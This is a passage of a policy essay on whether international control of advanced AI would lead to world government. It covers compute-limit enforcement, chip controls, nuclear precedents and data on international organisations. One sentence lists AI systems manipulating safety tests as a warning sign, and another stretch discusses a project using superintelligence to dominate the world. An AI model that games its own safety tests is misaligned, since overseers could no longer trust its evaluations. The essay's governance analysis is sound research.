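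2. Somebody has to choose those goals. The obvious arrangement gives the project's governing board the last word, including whenever the AI's written instructions are unclear or need changing. The board then controls the AI, and the later systems that it helps to build.
3. AGI speeds up AI research so much that superintelligence soon follows.
4. The project becomes so far ahead that it gains a "decisive strategic advantage", enough technological superiority to dominate the world completely. It might automate more than 99% of the economy, raise an army quickly, disarm other powers without bloodshed and stop anyone else from building superintelligence.
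5. The project now decides what happens next. It could share the technology or hand power to elected leaders, but only if it chose to.

A reader who asked the seven questions only when governments signed the project's charter would miss this danger. The charter might cover only AI research and leave every country its army, taxes and courts. Its most important clause, on who may change the AI's instructions, could look like a technical detail.

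The argument is weakest in the third and fourth steps. MacAskill and Hadshar consider an intelligence explosion fairly likely, but they do not know how fast it would be, how long it would last or whether one project could manage it without outside suppliers. Others might catch up or steal the model. Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who think espionage would soon erase any lead, and the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even from superintelligence. New inventions also have to be manufactured and procured. If that delays them for years, governments would have time to react, and the first project would be the richest organisation in the world but would not control it.

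MacAskill and Hadshar think a private company is the least likely kind of AI project to end up ruling, because its government can watch it and take it over by force. No higher government could do this to a national project, though foreign governments could threaten war or cut off essential chipmaking supplies until it shared the model. A project run by a group of countries would be the hardest to stop, because it would have more military power and fewer enemies, and might contain the whole chip supply chain.

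### What Forethought concludes

Forethought nevertheless finds that the risk of an accidental world government makes a multilateral project more desirable. MacAskill and Hadshar accept a higher chance that the project becomes a world government in exchange for a lower chance that one person rules it. If several governments controlled the project and one turned authoritarian, the others could resist. MacAskill and Hadshar prefer governments to companies for a similar reason. Once AGI existed, a company's chief executive might outwit or ignore the board.

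One proposal would limit control to a coalition of democracies, partly because the United States would be unlikely to give up so much power to a global democracy and might go ahead alone. Another argument it makes is that moving from one ruler to a hundred million represented citizens is a gain of eight orders of magnitude, while going on to all eight billion people adds only about one or two more. The proposal also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join. Counting the people represented is a poor guide to the value of including China, because the main benefit would be to remove the project's most powerful opponent, which has little to do with the number of extra viewpoints.

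Votes would be weighted, with the weights fixed in advance. With one vote per country, about 100 small countries would each have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States. With one vote per person, a country could win control by rapidly increasing its population, perhaps with digital citizens. Fixed weights prevent that, but MacAskill and Hadshar admit that the weights could become badly out of proportion as populations change.

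Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) uses Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network, as the model for a US-led "Intelsat for AGI". The arrangement would be temporary, and members would sign a binding promise to renegotiate it after some years, as Intelsat's members did. The most important difference is that Intelsat's partners could renegotiate because none of them had gained the power to ignore the others. If an AGI project had a decisive advantage, whoever controlled it could refuse to reopen the terms.

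The same problem affects countries outside the coalition, which might steal the model, cut corners on safety or attack rather than wait for a world government. MacAskill and Hadshar recognise this risk and therefore want the project to share major benefits and give credible reassurances about sovereignty. But a body able to disarm everyone else has no obvious way to make its promises credible. Guarantees would have to be in place before it gained that ability, perhaps through outside control of its chips or power supply.

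MacAskill and Hadshar hold these conclusions weakly. They say only that the prospect of an accidental world government makes such features more desirable, and they don't judge whether the features are best overall. Forethought published the note as work in progress from research it did not plan to continue.

### Who actually recommends global control

Guerreschi and *Taking control* recommend a global authority, as Baruch did on behalf of a government. Hausenloy and colleagues propose one but leave open whether it is the best answer or politically possible. Bostrom and Forethought's note analyse what concentrated global power could do and how it might arise. Forethought's Intelsat plan falls between proposal and analysis, as a tentative best guess about how to design an international project.

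Rendall and colleagues are also among the analysts. They list Baruch-style monopolies as an option but warn that these face the old obstacles, and they put more hope in joint research on AI safety. They argue that even rivals have a reason to share safety methods, because no country gains if another loses control of a superintelligence.

The distinction is easy to lose when a critic quotes or summarizes a paper. A writer may explain that some danger might require strong global governance, and the critic may report this as a demand for it. It helps to check whether the writer recommends an institution now, recommends it only if some condition holds, or just describes what would follow from it.

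### The tyranny objection

Anyone who recommends global control has to answer an objection Kant raised in his 1795 essay on perpetual peace. He preferred separate states, even quarrelling ones, to a single power that absorbed the rest. He thought that laws lose their force as a government's territory grows, and that a universal monarchy would become a "soulless despotism" and finally collapse into anarchy.

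The economist Bryan Caplan made a modern version of this objection in his 2008 chapter *The Totalitarian Threat*. He argued that totalitarian states have not lasted partly because new leaders could see how much better life was in freer countries, as happened when the Soviet Union and China loosened after the deaths of Stalin and Mao. A totalitarian world government would have no freer countries to be compared with, no foreign enemies and nowhere for its people to escape to. Caplan guessed that there was a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within a thousand years and last at least another thousand. He raised the figure to 25% if a world government of any kind emerged, and lowered it to 0.1% if the number of independent countries did not decline. These are one person's guesses, but his argument that a world government would make lasting totalitarianism more likely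 does not depend on the exact numbers.

AI could make the problem worse than either writer expected. Kant thought a global despotism would fall apart because a distant ruler could not govern so many people. A ruler with superintelligent administrators and police might be able to.

The objection applies more directly to world government than to an authority over AI alone. The member states of MAGIC would keep their armies and courts, and people could still compare one country with another. How much protection that gives depends on the technology. If advanced AI resembles nuclear power, the authority would have a valuable monopoly, but its members could still shut the authority down. If advanced AI brings a decisive advantage, the authority's staff or its strongest member could seize far more power than the treaty gave them. So the more powerful people expect superintelligence to be, the more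 reason they have to fear a monopoly on it, even one they designed themselves.

Supporters of international control reply that an uncontrolled race could concentrate power too. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should stay ahead, spend part of its lead on safety and then negotiate an international regime from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues answer that China might start a war to prevent this, that Washington might not care enough about safety, and that an American monopoly could empower dictators at home. A country or company that won the race would have no treaty, foreign partners or agreed limits to restrain it.

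That is a strong reply to someone who prefers a race with a single winner, but it does not answer someone who wants several independent countries to keep comparable AI, as Plan A proposes, or ownership spread among many investors. Caplan's reasoning favours spreading control in these ways over both a global laboratory and a victorious national one. But every additional developer adds another chance of an accident or misuse, which was the reason for proposing a monopoly.

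Designers can reduce the danger that an international body's facilities will be seized, but they cannot remove it. The Acheson-Lilienthal plan put the Authority's plants in many countries so that nobody could capture all of them at once. MAGIC would lose that protection by using a single guarded site for secrecy, although Hausenloy and colleagues would consider a network of fewer than ten laboratories. Spreading out the sites also has a drawback, because each host government could seize the advanced AI laboratory on its own soil. Baruch wanted this kind of seizure to be punished without a veto.

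## Can limits on AI be enforced without a world government?

Kant and Caplan worried about what a global authority might do with its power. Some opponents of limits on AI further claim that any lasting limit would lead to a world government, whatever its supporters intended. If they are right, a treaty like MIRI's would be only the first step towards one.

### The argument for a world government

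At its strongest, the argument has three steps:

1. A lasting limit must bind every state that could build the forbidden AI, because one exception would defeat it.
2. Some state will eventually break the limit, since it would gain enormously and building gets cheaper every year.
3. Other states cannot be relied on to stop the cheat, since each decides for itself whether to act. Only an authority above them all could do so.

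In a 2023 essay, the researcher Matthew Barnett argued, with stated uncertainty, that pausing AI for more than a few decades would plausibly need a global police state. Barnett put the chance of an indefinite pause, meaning restrictions with no fixed end date that hold back advanced AI for more than ten years, at between 10% and 50%. The essay compared AI with tax havens. Most governments want to tax capital, but a small country can always gain by charging less, so havens survive every attempt to close them. A country that built advanced AI alone would gain far more, and might within a decade become richer than the rest of the world combined. As training became cheaper, the authorities would also have to monitor ordinary computers and suppress research papers. Barnett did not accuse supporters of a pause of wanting a police state, and left open whether a brief pause would be worthwhile.

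The comparison with tax havens is weaker than it looks. Large countries find havens annoying but do not see them as a threat to their survival, and have never pressured them the way they have pressured Iran.

Others have since made the same argument. *AI pause will likely backfire*, also from 2023, argues that global enforcement of a pause would raise the risk of "permanent global tyranny". In October 2025 more than 32,000 people signed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. According to the blog post *New statement calls for not building superintelligence*, the policy writer Dean Ball objected that only a global organisation with essentially unchecked power could deliver this, and that the result would be worse. One reply was that countries already ban unsafe technologies without centralising power. *Draconian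 measures can increase the risk of irrevocable* makes a narrower argument that is harder to answer, which is that whoever ran a system controlling the world's computing power would hold great power. That could apply to two governments acting under a treaty as much as to a world state.

### How fast a limit on computing power erodes

The argument depends heavily on training needing less compute over time, and the rate of decline determines how much time a treaty would have. Suppose that governments approve and monitor every training run above 10^22 FLOP, as MIRI proposes. A model that needs 10^24 FLOP today would no longer be covered once better methods had cut the requirement a hundredfold. If the requirement falls by a factor *f* each year, this takes log 100 ÷ log *f* years, or 4.2 years at the threefold annual fall that MIRI assumed in its agreement.

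Newer estimates of the yearly fall disagree widely. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) draws on measurements that imply a fall of roughly 2.5 to 3.2 times. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two to six times. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) gives a best guess of ten times, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between two and fifty. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) puts the fall between 16 and 60 times for models released from 2023 to 2025.

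| Fall per year | Basis | Years until a 10^24 FLOP model needs only 10^22 | Years until a 10^26 FLOP model does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | Image classifiers | 5.0 | 10.0 |
| 3.2 times | Prices for running open models, adjusted for hardware | 3.9 | 7.9 |
| 10 times | Epoch AI's best guess | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 16 times | MIRI, median | 1.7 | 3.3 |
| 60 times | MIRI, weighted average | 1.1 | 2.2 |

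The last column matters most for a treaty signed now, because the largest training runs have probably passed 10^26 FLOP. On these figures, in two to ten years someone could train a model like today's strongest without approval. A single H100 chip can perform 10^22 operations in just under four months, so beyond that point officials would have to track individual chips.

The high estimates may overstate the fall. MIRI's method draws a line through the most efficient models to reach each test score, and Epoch AI warns that such lines rest on a handful of models. One such line implied a 30,000-fold fall per year. The low estimates may understate the fall because they mostly leave out post-training, the refinement of a model after its main training run, which has driven much recent progress.

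*Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, written by Leahy and Alfour for ControlAI, cites an estimate by the former OpenAI researcher Andrej Karpathy that the original GPT-2 may have cost $43,000 to train in 2019, and that an equivalent model now costs $73. On those figures, the cost fell by a factor of about 2.5 a year, including the effect of cheaper chips. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) puts the gain from chips alone at about 1.5 times a year, enough to cancel a tenfold rise in chip prices within six years.

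A ban on large training runs would probably slow the fall in the computation needed to reach a given ability. According to Epoch AI, some of the best inventions save more computation the larger the training run. In one experiment, the transformer needed 6 times less computation than an older design at a small scale and 26 times less at a scale thirty times larger. Developers can also save computation through distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a stronger one, but this cannot take them beyond the strongest existing model. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) therefore suggests that abilities would eventually stagnate if computing power stopped growing, though a long limit might also push researchers to find better methods for small runs.

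Limits are harder to enforce on models below the frontier. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that the computation needed for modest abilities fell by a factor of up to 8,000 over the period it studied, while improvements shared across the industry raised efficiency by a factor of only 7.5. A treaty would therefore probably lose control of existing abilities long before it lost control of abilities nobody has reached yet.

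As research makes the line less effective, governments can lower it and police smaller computers, or they can restrict that research. Peter Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, expects governments to need both. He works at MIRI and supports the kind of limit that Matthew Barnett opposes, but agrees with him that holding AI back for more than a few months would require some research restrictions. Enforcement could include the interviews with researchers that MIRI proposed, and internet providers might look for data traffic suggesting that many small clusters are training one model together. If AI systems learned to do the research, rules for human researchers would achieve much less.

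Limits would be harder to enforce if someone trained a catastrophically dangerous model before they took effect. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few chips can run it. The weights of the largest open models fit in about one terabyte, and no government could prove to another that it had deleted every copy. The limits would then have to cover almost every small cluster from the start.

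Matthew Barnett was therefore right that policing would have to widen, but it is less clear that this would require a world government. National police could do the searching while foreign inspectors checked their work, and each state would keep its own laws and courts. People might lose as much privacy under that arrangement as under a world state, even though no state gave up its sovereignty. A world government would need the same searches to find hidden chips, so it wouldn't find them more easily, but it could compel a national government that refused to search.

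### Controlling the chips

A limit does not have to bind every state if most states cannot get the equipment. Few companies make advanced AI chips, and they would be hard to replace because, as Peter Barnett points out, new ways of making chips have historically taken decades to mature. The countries that host these companies could cap other countries' AI without governing them. *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, responds to the worry about tyranny by arguing that a ban that began today would not need to be particularly invasive, because cutting-edge AI still takes so many specialised chips and so much electricity. Based on the calculation above, that may not be true of a ban that began in five years.

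The American effort to keep advanced chips from China shows the gaps in such controls. China has been barred from buying the most advanced lithography machines since 2019, but Tech Policy Press' *Technology restrictions have become a central instrument of economic statecraft* reports that Dutch sales of other advanced lithography equipment to China doubled in 2023 and again in 2024. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* describes how Chinese companies can also rent American chips in Southeast Asian data centres. In November 2026 Washington issued a rule against large overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies. According to GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate*, the rule also requires licences for chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials feared that buyers would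 pass the chips on.

The United States has deliberately loosened some of its own controls on AI chips. *A Strategy of Extraction* (Bauerle Danzman 2026) recounts how the Trump administration let Nvidia and AMD resume sales of AI chips to China in August 2025 in return for 15% of the revenue, and approved sales of a more capable Nvidia chip that December. In December 2026, Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* still described American policy as undecided between making deals with China and enforcing the controls firmly. A country with its own commercial interests may not keep enforcing limits strictly for decades.

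During the Cold War, Western countries restricted technology sales to the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom, which expanded its controls over time. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) concludes that the expansion weakened enforcement and encouraged members to defect, and that the Soviet Union still obtained key technologies.

These controls all set one group of countries against a rival that was trying hard to evade them. A joint limit would be easier to enforce because China would have promised to hunt for smuggled chips instead of buying them. But chips already in private hands would remain difficult to find, and China is spending heavily on its own chip industry. Control of the chip supply could help enforce a limit for some years, but it will become less effective as more countries learn to make the chips.

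### Powerful states as the enforcers

Supporters of a ban mostly want powerful countries to enforce it. Leahy and Alfour propose an agreement that takes effect only once enough countries have joined, so that none has to go first. Members would punish violators with export controls, sanctions, tariffs and trade embargoes, and would keep a right of self-defence against a country that pursued superintelligence. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, describes a scenario in which the leaders of the United States, China, Russia, Germany, Japan and Britain announce that they will treat any attempt to build superintelligence as a threat to their own lives. Even a leader who thought they were mistaken would probably not want to defy them.

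Governments can already stop their own companies quickly. MacCarthy's *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (2026) describes American export controls as a de facto licensing regime, in which officials decide which AI models a company may release and to whom, and reports that China is moving towards something similar. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend its most capable models. The company could comply only by switching them off for everyone, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*. One national agency thus withdrew a product worldwide without any international body. But Anthropic pointed out that rival systems could reproduce the vulnerability behind the order, and the department did not have the same power over foreign rivals.

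Limits on AI would be hardest to enforce against the United States and China. Neither has a stronger state above it, so only the other's threats would deter it from a violation. Peter Barnett admits that leaders might be unwilling to commit to using force, but thinks that leaders worried enough to restrain their own AI would probably also be worried enough to act.

Whether a state would cheat on limits to AI depends on what its leaders believe. In *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that some state might be reckless enough to cheat if it saw a 95% chance of great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. They think those odds are far too optimistic, and that a leader who understood the danger would have no more reason to cheat than to start a nuclear war. They therefore expect an assurance game, in which each state prefers to comply as long as the others do. In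 a 2023 essay, Matthew Barnett expects a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state gains by cheating whatever the others do, because he sees AI as a source of immense wealth and finds the arguments for catastrophe weak.

The two positions are more consistent than they appear. If Matthew Barnett is right about the danger, a ban would need enormous force and serve little purpose, which is a good reason not to attempt one. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right and everyone knows it, a ban would need much less force. The troubling case is in between, where superintelligence really is deadly but some powerful government doubts it, because deterrence would then have to work against a country that expected to win.

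Judged by the seven questions, such a coalition is not a world government. It would deal with one subject, its members would use their own forces, and any of them could leave. A small country threatened with bombing might not care about the difference, since either way it would be obeying rules that others had made. The difference matters more for the coalition, which could break up over an unrelated quarrel about trade or Taiwan.

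### What the nuclear record shows

Both sides cite the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It recognised five nuclear-armed states: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. Four more countries have nuclear weapons today: India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Israel has never confirmed its arsenal, and probably had its first weapons shortly before the treaty took effect.

The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI*, a 2026 opinion article, treats the four newcomers to nuclear weapons as proof that a treaty like the nuclear one would fail for AI. It credits most of the restraint to American power, not the treaty. Most allies did not build nuclear weapons because they believed the United States would defend them, whereas Israel built its own when American support was uncertain. Most South Koreans now want nuclear weapons, and Japanese politicians openly discuss them.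 *If Anyone Builds It* counts the same history as a success because the world has gone eighty years without a nuclear war. It cites the American strike on Iran in June 2025 as a precedent for enforcement, and suggests that a delay of eighty years might be enough for superintelligence too.

Neither reading supports the claim that only a world government can enforce a limit, because no authority stood above states in either case. If the Free Beacon is right, a powerful state held back the spread of nuclear weapons through alliances and threats. If the treaty deserves more of the credit, it worked through inspectors who had no police force.

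The nuclear record supports the claim that somebody will defect. Whether that ruins an AI limit depends on how much harm one defector can do. The world has lived with nine nuclear powers because a country that gets the bomb does not destroy the others by doing so. Supporters of a ban on superintelligence believe that building it even once would kill everyone, and by that standard a treaty with four failures in half a century has not worked. For a limit meant to reduce accidents or slow a race, matching the nuclear record would be quite a good result.

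AI also differs from nuclear weapons in the materials it requires. In a 2026 discussion on the economist Robin Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, one participant argued that governments had largely controlled nuclear weapons without a world government. Another replied that the inputs for a bomb were far more limited than those for AI, and had stayed limited for a long time. The reply is correct about the trend, because better methods let a chip do more each year, while uranium does not become a hundred times more effective every few years. The Australian Institute of International Affairs also doubts that nuclear arms control can be a model for enforcement, though it recommends it as a model for red lines, thresholds and crisis channels.

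### Trade pressure

Most proposals would use trade pressure first and bomb data centres only as a last resort. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They want the United States to be ready to threaten to restrict trade to bring about a mutual slowdown in AI development.

China has shown that it can answer such threats. According to GZERO Media, its retaliation in the 2025 trade war made President Trump back down. NDTV reports that in the truce that followed, China guaranteed supplies of rare earths, metals needed for precision-guided missiles and drones, in return for lower tariffs. American data centres also depend on Chinese components.

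This mutual dependence could help the United States and China enforce a treaty they had both signed, since each could punish the other for cheating without asking a global body. It is less useful for forcing either of them to sign. Trade pressure works best on countries that depend on the United States or China more than those two depend on them, as most countries do.

### Peer review and blacklists

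Trager's proposed standards body would use peer review and blacklists, copied from the system against money laundering. Shlomit Wagman, who chaired the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, defends a version that could include both the United States and China. Her version, described in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman 2026), is meant to make cheating detectable and its consequences serious enough that keeping the agreement becomes the rational choice, without perfect verification or trust.

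The agreement would set out in advance when to slow AI development, rather than limit its speed at all times. Governments would watch for warning signs such as a rapid rise in AI systems doing AI research on their own, more sophisticated attempts to manipulate safety tests, or unusual jumps in chip use. If the signs showed that a dangerous ability was approaching faster than the safeguards, companies would slow or pause specified kinds of work. The United States and China would have less to agree on, but the hardest judgement would remain, because they could interpret the same warning signs differently, as they do over one Chinese model in the story of *AI 2040*.

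Wagman (2026) also cites the reach of the financial rules, reporting in *I helped design the system that brought down ISIS financing* that more than 120 countries have adopted the crypto-asset framework Wagman helped to shape.

Peer review of countries' money laundering controls can do a lot of good even though laundering continues, because each improvement reduces the total. But a review every few years would be a poor defence against a single secret AI project, because that project would need to succeed only once.

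### How much enforcement each limit needs

The dispute over world government becomes easier to settle once the length and purpose of a limit are clear.

A temporary slowdown, lasting months or a few years, needs the least change. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, distinguishes pausing AI (halting it and later resuming) from "pacing" it (choosing how fast it proceeds), and warns that nobody yet knows what pacing would involve. However the slowdown worked, most of the relevant chips would still be in large, visible data centres when it ended, so two governments could watch each other. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* (2023) describes an older proposal to pause AI only until governments had set up regulators, and to restrict chip exports to countries that refused to cooperate.

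The United States might be able to slow its AI development without an agreement. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* (December 2026) estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. If American companies slowed down, China would have less to copy, so the American lead would shrink by less than people expect. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) takes the usual view that a one-sided slowdown does not work. ChinaTalk's estimate is a reason to doubt that a short slowdown would give China the lead, but it becomes less reliable the longer the slowdown lasts, because Chinese companies would have time to develop their own methods.

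The argument for a world government is strongest in the case of a lasting ban on superintelligence. By every estimate in the table above, the computation needed to match today's strongest models will fall far below any practical monitoring threshold over several decades. Governments would then have to restrict research and search for small clusters, and the coalition behind the ban would have to survive many changes of leader. But if the policing became intolerable, countries might well abandon the ban before they built a global state to save it. Supporters would be disappointed if the ban collapsed after twenty years, but safety researchers would have had that time to work.

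Routine safety rules, such as testing before release and reporting incidents, can still work despite a good deal of cheating. They do not need every country to take part, because governments can keep untested models out of their own markets. Peer review and trade pressure are well suited to enforcing these rules. If a country's regulator let one dangerous model through, other countries could press the country to fix the regulator's faults at the next review.

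## Do international bodies tend to grow into governments?

A critic could accept that peer review and trade pressure are enough for routine safety rules, and still object that the body in charge of them would outgrow that role. Governments might begin with a shared test protocol, add inspectors and then licences, and eventually be unable to refuse the authority they had built. Researchers can check this claim against records of hundreds of international organisations since 1815. For the critic to be right, a typical body would have to survive, gain power and move into new subjects, and its members would have to be unable to stop it.

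### How much power organisations have gained

The critic's best evidence comes from the Measure of International Authority, which scores 76 organisations yearly from 1950 to 2010 on delegation (power given to staff or judges) and pooling (votes that can bind a state against its will). On both scales, 0 means that governments keep complete control and 1 means that they have given it up (Hooghe, Marks and colleagues, *From Scoring to Aggregation*, 2017). The averages below cover the 51 organisations that existed throughout the period from 1975 to 2010.

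| Average score | 1975 | 1992 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegation | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| Pooling | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.35 |

The critic is right about the direction of change. The scores for delegation and pooling both rose, mostly after 1992. The rise in delegation is about as large as the change from one-off arbitration between governments to a permanent court that hears private complaints and can authorise retaliation. The rise in pooling is about as large as a move from consensus to requiring a large majority in two of the six kinds of decision. Delegation changed in 49 of the 76 organisations and rose in 44 of those. Pooling rose in 37, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 27. *Are international organisations in decline?* (Debre and Dijkstra, 2023) reviews several datasets and also finds that authority mostly grows or stalls and seldom falls.

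But the change has been slow. At the pace of 1992 to 2010, average delegation would take more than two centuries to reach the top of the scale, and an organisation at the top could still have no police. Having more power also doesn't seem to lead an organisation to gain more. Hooghe and colleagues found almost no link between how much delegation an organisation typically had and how much its score changed. Most of the organisations with a lot of pooling had it from the start, and change was most common among those with little. The averages may also overstate growth, because they leave out every organisation that ceased to exist during the period.

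The dataset contains only two cases in which a permanent secretariat made final decisions. Elsewhere, secretariats help set the agenda, for example by drafting the budget or proposing policies, and leave the decision to others.

### Broad and narrow bodies

*A Theory of International Organization* (Hooghe, Lenz and Marks, 2019) sorts 76 international organisations by the purpose stated in their founding documents. In 32 the purpose was open-ended, like the European Union's "ever closer union", and in 44 it was a specific task. The book also counts how many of 25 policy areas each organisation covered. By 2010 the open-ended organisations had added an average of 6.2 areas since their founding, while those with a specific task had added about one.

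Membership followed the opposite pattern. The median open-ended organisation had 10 members, and the median task-specific one had 110. Hooghe and colleagues explain that states make open-ended commitments only to countries whose people share many of their norms, and that this common ground shrinks quickly as a small group expands. Of the 32 open-ended organisations, 28 required a unanimous vote to admit a new member. To become a world government, a body would have to widen both its subjects and its membership, and few organisations do both. The United Nations comes closest, since nearly every state is a member and it covers almost as many subjects as a state does, but five countries can veto the use of its strongest powers.

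A worldwide body whose charter gives it the task of testing AI models would belong to the type that rarely expands. One chartered "to govern AI for the benefit of humanity" would be much closer to the open-ended type. But the wording itself may not be what limits a body. Governments that want a limited organisation tend to write a limited charter, so a narrow charter may only show that the founding governments were cautious, and later governments might not be.

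### How often organisations die or stall

Many organisations do not last long enough to become powerful. *Death of international organizations* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2018) traces 561 bodies that governments created between 1815 and 2005. By 2015, 218 of them (39%) had ceased to exist, at an average age of 23. Members dissolved 58 and let 48 fade away. Another 61 gave way to a successor, and 40 merged with another body or became part of one. Another organisation therefore took over in nearly half of the cases, so a body's work does not always return to national governments when it closes. For example, the United Nations, which has stronger powers, replaced the League of Nations.

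Other organisations survive but do very little. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, examined international economic organisations since 1950 and classed about 52% as functioning, 38% as "zombies" and 10% as dead. A zombie can revive, as the Arab Maghreb Union did when it resumed meetings in 2012 after stopping in 1994. Gray's *Operationalizing Institutional Vitality* (2026) argues that stagnation is not necessarily failure, because continued meetings preserve an organisation's legal authority and its members' habit of working together. Someone who fears that authority could see this as a reason to worry about stagnant organisations too.

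An AI body would probably have a better chance of survival than most international organisations. In Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's data, 28% of worldwide organisations had died, compared with 41% of regional ones, and technical bodies also had a lower risk of dying. *The Death of Major International Organizations* counts only 21 major ones that have died since 1815. Critics therefore cannot rely on an unwelcome AI agency disappearing. Organisations can lose influence without dying, though. Debre and Dijkstra found that national leaders' mentions of 34 leading organisations in their annual speeches to the UN General Assembly peaked in 1996 and have since fallen back to Cold War levels.

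### From coal and steel to the European Union

The European Union is the critic's strongest example, because it began with two industries and now makes law in many fields.

| Year | What happened | Did the member states consent? |
|---|---|---|
| 1951 | Six countries agreed to put coal and steel under a High Authority, whose officials could make some final decisions | Yes, by a treaty that would last 50 years |
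| 1954 | A plan for a European army collapsed | No, the French parliament refused |
| 1957 | The Treaty of Rome added a common market, farming and competition | Yes, by treaty |
| 1963–64 | The European Court ruled that people could rely on Community law in national courts, and that it overrode national law | Not in advance; three of the six governments had argued against the first ruling |
| 1986 | The Single European Act brought in majority votes on most laws for the single market | Yes, by treaty |
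| 1992 | The Maastricht Treaty created the EU and planned a common currency | Yes, by treaty, though Denmark ratified only after winning exemptions |
| 2007 | The Lisbon Treaty extended majority voting and spelled out a right to leave | Yes, by treaty, after French and Dutch voters had rejected an earlier text |

Governments agreed to every EU treaty, but voters sometimes rejected one. After French and Dutch voters rejected the proposed EU constitution in 2005, governments moved much of its text into the Lisbon Treaty, which both countries ratified through their parliaments. Irish voters rejected the Lisbon Treaty in 2008 and approved it in 2009, after their government had obtained guarantees on subjects such as tax and neutrality.

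The court rulings of 1963 and 1964 are the critic's strongest evidence, because no government had voted for them. The six member states could have reversed the rulings by amending the treaty, but an amendment needed all six to agree, so any government that liked the rulings could block it. The same unanimity rule also made it hard for governments to give the Community new powers.

International officials can also lose some of their power to decide as their organization takes on more subjects, as happened in the European Community. The High Authority, one of the two cases of a secretariat with the final say, decided its own budget and some policies between 1952 and 1967. The European Commission, which replaced it, mostly proposes laws that ministers and the European Parliament then adopt. The European army that the French parliament rejected in 1954 still does not exist, so in seventy years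 the EU has moved very little toward having its own armed force.

### Nuclear inspection after Iraq

The International Atomic Energy Agency grew differently, by gaining more access within a single subject. Until 1991 its inspectors concentrated on the nuclear material that countries declared. After the Gulf War they discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme, and according to *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)*, some of the work took place in buildings next to the ones they were inspecting.

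The UN Security Council gave inspectors in Iraq powers that went far beyond any ordinary inspection agreement, and these powers applied to Iraq alone. The IAEA counted more than 1,000 inspections at over 200 sites in six years. Iraq had accepted the terms after losing a war, so its consent meant little, and in September 1991 it held a team of inspectors in a Baghdad car park for four days.

For other countries, the agency's board of governments affirmed in 1992 that the standard inspection agreement had always covered undeclared material, as *INFCIRC 153 After 25 Years* recounts. The board later decided that the agreement also covered a first group of tougher measures. Countries outside the board therefore faced closer inspection without signing anything new. The European Court had similarly extended Community law by interpreting an existing text, but in the agency's case governments interpreted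 the text.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) could not justify every measure it wanted by interpreting its existing authority. The remaining measures needed new legal authority, so in May 1997 its board approved the additional protocol and left each country to decide whether to sign. A draft text from a later conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, quoted by Hiroshima for Peace, describes signing as "the sovereign decision of any State". Brazil opposes making the protocol the standard. At the end of 2024, according to Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*, 137 of the 188 countries without nuclear weapons had both a basic safeguards agreement and an additional protocol in force, and 47 had only the basic agreement.

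Countries could refuse the protocol, and a quarter of them still had not accepted it 27 years later. States sometimes ratify it because others demand it in return for nuclear cooperation, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Countries have also withdrawn their cooperation, as when North Korea refused a special inspection in 1993 and Iran stopped applying the protocol in February 2021.

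### Bodies that stayed small or lost members

The European Commission for the Control of the Danube had powers that few international bodies have had since. The Treaty of Paris created it in 1856 to keep the lower Danube open to shipping. According to Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, it had its own ships, police and courts, collected fees from vessels, borrowed on private markets and issued binding rules without asking its members to approve them. It never governed anything except the river. The victors of the First World War removed Germany, Austria, Russia and Turkey from it, and it ended in 1939 as the Western powers lost control of the waterway.

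The commission for the Rhine dates from 1815 and still exists. Its delegation score was zero in every year from 1950 to 2010.

States can also hold a body back by staying out or leaving. Hooghe and colleagues describe the International Whaling Commission as a body with worldwide ambitions that many states refused to join, and Japan left it in 2019 to resume commercial whaling. However, Debre and Dijkstra report that only 23 of 534 organisations ended up with fewer members than they had at their founding. *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* finds that an organisation's risk of death rises with the share of members that leave, and that leading regional powers often rejoin, frequently after reforms. Powerful countries can thus bargain for changes by leaving, which small countries usually cannot do.

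### What makes a body grow

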